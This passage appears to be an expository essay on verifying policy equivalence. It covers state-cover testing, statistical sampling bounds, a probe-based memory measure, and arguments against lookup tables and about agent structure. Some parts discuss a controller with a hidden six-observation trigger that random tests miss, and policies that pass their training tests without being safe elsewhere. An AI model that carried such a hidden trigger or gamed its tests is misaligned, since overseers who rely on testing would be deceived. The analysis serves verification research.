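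An engineer who tries all 10⁶ sequences of six observations, resetting the controller each time, is certain to find the trigger. Agreement on all of them proves equivalence for any controller with at most six memory states. It also proves equivalence for many larger controllers, because what matters is how many observations it takes to reach each state. If every state is at most five observations from the start, the million sequences try every observation in every state. Such a controller can have up to

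1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁵ = 111,111

memory states.

Vaandrager and Melse use this idea to replace the limit on the number of states. They assume that a tester can reach every state of the unknown machine by a sequence from the state cover followed by at most k further inputs. They prove that the W-method and several of its refinements also work under this assumption, while three other established methods can miss faults. For a network server model with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 covers machines with up to 9,309 states.

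The engineer still has to justify the limit on depth. A trigger seven observations long requires a memory state that takes six observations to reach, so the million tests would miss it.

### What random tests can claim

Without a limit on states or depth, an engineer can still estimate how often two policies disagree. Suppose that N scenarios are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and two deterministic policies behave identically in all of them. If the probability of a disagreement were greater than ε, this would happen with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. Choosing N so that

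(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ

allows the engineer to conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policies disagree in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this takes 2,995 scenarios. For ε = 10⁻⁶, it takes about three million, the same number as for the trigger.

The calculation needs no limit on the size of the policies, so it also works for large neural networks. Curcio and colleagues base their safety guarantee on the same kind of reasoning, known as statistical model checking. After each retraining, they test the policy on new scenarios. This is essential because a policy trained on a set of tests may pass them without being safe elsewhere.

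The conclusion holds only for the distribution that the engineer sampled and for runs of the tested length. If some scenarios are up to c times as likely in use as in the tests, the bound rises from ε to c · ε. With ε = 0.001 and c = 100, the policies could disagree in up to a tenth of all runs. The tests give no bound on disagreement in scenarios that they could never produce.

The trigger's six observations have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in that order when all observations are equally likely. But they might be the ordinary sequence on a robot's route, and the robot would then take the wrong action on every lap.

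### Probing a policy for memory

If policies choose their actions at random, a single difference between two runs does not show that the policies differ, so we have to compare probabilities. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, proposes a way to do this that focuses on memory. A probe is an interaction that gives the policy some information. The policy then receives a fixed observation o\*, and we record its action probabilities, averaged over the internal states that the probe may have produced. R_π(p, o\*) denotes this average for policy π and probe p.

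Two policies π₁ and π₂ are ε-behaviourally equivalent for a set of probes if, for every probe p in the set,

‖R_π₁(p, o\*) − R_π₂(p, o\*)‖₁ ≤ ε,

where the left-hand side is the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 2 for policies that never choose the same action.

The result depends heavily on the choice of probes. Suppose o\* is cell 1 and the two probes are the observation 0 and the sequence 0, 1, 2. Controller C repeats R, R, L, L. At cell 1, both H and C move right after the first probe and left after the second, so they are equivalent with ε = 0 for these probes. If we add an empty probe, cell 1 becomes the first observation. H then moves left and C moves right, so their distance is 2.

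The same measure can show whether a single policy uses its memory. Galozy compares the policy's responses to two probes and calls the difference d(π). Suppose that, in the maze with a single arrow, the probes are a left and a right arrow and o\* is the junction. Then the controller with one bit of memory has d = 2, while any memoryless controller has d = 0.

A low d limits performance when the two probes call for different actions. If a wrong action costs at least Δ, Galozy proves that the policy loses at least (Δ/2) · (1 − d) compared with the best possible return in the worse of the two cases. We can improve this to

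(Δ/2) · (1 − d/2),

because when the probability of one action rises by x, the probabilities of the others must fall by x in total, which adds 2x to the sum of differences. For d = 1, the original bound is 0, while the improved one shows a loss of at least Δ/4. Nayebi's theorem makes a similar connection between low regret and memory, for agents that bet on future observations.

Mixing two policies can remove this dependence on memory, as Galozy proves with the following construction. One policy turns towards the arrow's side at the junction and another turns the opposite way. Both have d = 2. A policy that follows each with probability one half turns left half the time, whichever way the arrow pointed, so its d is 0. Galozy also shows that the d of a mixture is never greater than the weighted average of the original policies' d values.

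The mixed policy may still store the arrow and use it in its calculations. Someone who knew which of the two policies it was following could detect this dependence, but the actions alone do not reveal it. The theorem is about mixing action probabilities, so it does not directly apply to averaging the weights of two networks, which generally gives different probabilities.

A policy can also become less dependent on memory with little change in its score. In one experiment, Galozy trained recurrent policies to remember which of two modes they had observed, until d exceeded 1.90, then continued training with one mode more common than the other. When the common mode made up 60% of cases, d ended at 1.94 on average, but at 98% it fell to 1.37, with large differences between runs. Performance in the rare mode then got worse, but the return under the training distribution stayed close to the optimum,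 so tests drawn from that distribution would have shown little change in the score.

### Ruling out a lookup table

Two policies that agree on every test may still work in different ways. For any finite set of tests, a lookup table that lists the correct action for each tested history will pass them all without calculating anything about the task.

Harwood shows in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* that knowing a program's length can rule out the possibility that it looks up its answers in a table. A table grows with the number of tests, while a program that calculates the answers has a fixed length. If a program passes enough tests for its length, it is too short to contain the table.

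To make this precise, suppose a table has M entries in total, counting inputs and outputs separately, and entry i occurs mᵢ times. The program may compress the entries with any code that it can decode unambiguously. The best such code gives frequent entries shorter codewords, of length log₂(M/mᵢ), ignoring rounding. The table then needs at least

Σᵢ mᵢ · log₂(M/mᵢ)

bits, not counting the instructions for decoding and searching it.

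For example, suppose we test a controller on N different histories, and the correct action is L after half of them and R after the other half. Each history occurs once among the table's 2N entries and each action occurs N/2 times, so the table needs at least N · log₂(2N) + 2N bits. For 1,000 histories, this is about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes. A shorter program that passes all 1,000 tests is not a table of this kind. To rule out such a table in the same way for a network with a billion sixteen-bit weights, we would need about 500 million histories.

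The argument depends on Harwood's definition, under which a table must contain every input as well as every output. A program could instead put the histories in a fixed order and store only the actions, which takes one bit per history when there are two actions. A reader of the post similarly objected that a program might first convert its input into a shorter index. Harwood agreed that ruling out every use of a table depends on the number of different outputs. Most controllers have few actions, so the bound is weak for them.

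Many programs also combine calculation with a table. H, for example, updates its bit and then looks up the action in a table with six entries, one for each combination of bit and cell. Harwood would not count such a program as a lookup table, because it works for histories of any length.

Even when the argument succeeds, it doesn't show which program the controller runs. The controller with the six-observation trigger is short and is not a table of histories, but it differs from the memoryless controller it copies.

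### Policies that outgrow every constant rule

In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Cross rules out lookup tables without using program length. Cross considers a sequence of increasingly large finite environments, each with a finite set of goals. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all pairs of starting state and goal. A finite automaton implements the policy by reading the history, the starting state and the goal as a string of symbols, and the state it ends in determines the action.

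A lookup table policy lists actions for finitely many inputs and uses one default action for all others. The proof has four steps:

1. Every input includes the starting state and the goal, so a finite table mentions only finitely many pairs of them.
2. For every other pair, the policy performs its default action at each step and succeeds exactly as often as a constant policy that always performs this action.
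3. The table can therefore improve on the constant policy by at most a fixed amount, however large the environments get. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every constant policy, it cannot be a lookup table.
4. Such a policy must produce at least two different actions for infinitely many inputs each. The automaton has only finitely many states, so for each of these actions there must be a cycle that it can repeat any number of times before ending with that action.

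Cross calls these two distinct "classifying" cycles. They show that the policy treats infinitely many inputs alike because those inputs share some pattern, whereas a table lists each input separately.

For example, let the nth maze have 2ⁿ exits, each of which is a goal, and n junctions in a row on every route from the entrance, where every run starts. A policy that always turns left reaches one exit in each maze, as does one that always turns right. Suppose that signs at the junctions point towards the current goal and that the last input symbol is the latest sign. A policy that follows the signs reaches all 2ⁿ exits. Its automaton needs only two states, one for each direction. It stays in its current state if the next symbol points the same way, which gives the two cycles.

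The growth condition can exclude good policies. In a corridor of n cells where the goal is either the left or the right end, a policy that always moves right reaches its goal in about half the cases. A perfect policy is only twice as good, so its performance doesn't grow faster in Cross's sense, and the theorem gives no information about its structure.

### How far this is from an agent

Cross's theorem is a first step towards solving the agent structure problem, the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair describes an agent as having a model of the world, a planning component that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of its values, which it uses to choose among those results.

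The sign-following policy has two classifying cycles but none of these components. A thermostat's automaton also has two cycles, one for "too cold" and one for "warm enough". Even the word "distinct" is weak, since a controller that alternates between L and R whatever it observes has a single loop through both of its states, and Cross includes such loops among the examples. Cross acknowledges that the theorem is far from establishing agent structure and suggests that stronger assumptions about the environments might reveal components such as world models.

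Altair outlines the kind of result that would show more. One would run every policy in a varied class of environments, keep only those that perform well, and exclude tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. A theorem would then give the minimum degree of agent structure that the remaining policies must have, depending on their performance, description length and running time. Altair stresses that this isn't yet a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "degree of agent structure", are still undefined.

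The environments would have to be varied enough that simple rules fail. In Altair's example, a class of mazes without loops, a policy that always follows the left wall will find the exit without a model or a plan. Altair also thinks some policies might perform perfectly without any agent structure, and would find a proof of this just as valuable.

Harwood takes the opposing view that many structures can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone implies almost nothing about which of them is present. For example, one program for the patrol robot could consist of H's bit and its table of six entries. Another could simulate the corridor at every step, compare possible routes and choose the next move of the best patrol. If both programs give the same action after every history, they have the same minimal Mealy machine, so no test of their actions can show which of them plans.

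This difference may not matter to someone who cares only about actions. A commenter on Harwood's post argued that if two programs agree on all inputs, only side effects such as the heat they produce can distinguish them. Harwood replied that real tests never cover all inputs, and that knowing how a program works helps to predict what it will do on untested ones. For instance, if the corridor had a fourth cell, the planning program could compute a new patrol once someone updated its model, but the table would have no entry for the new cell.
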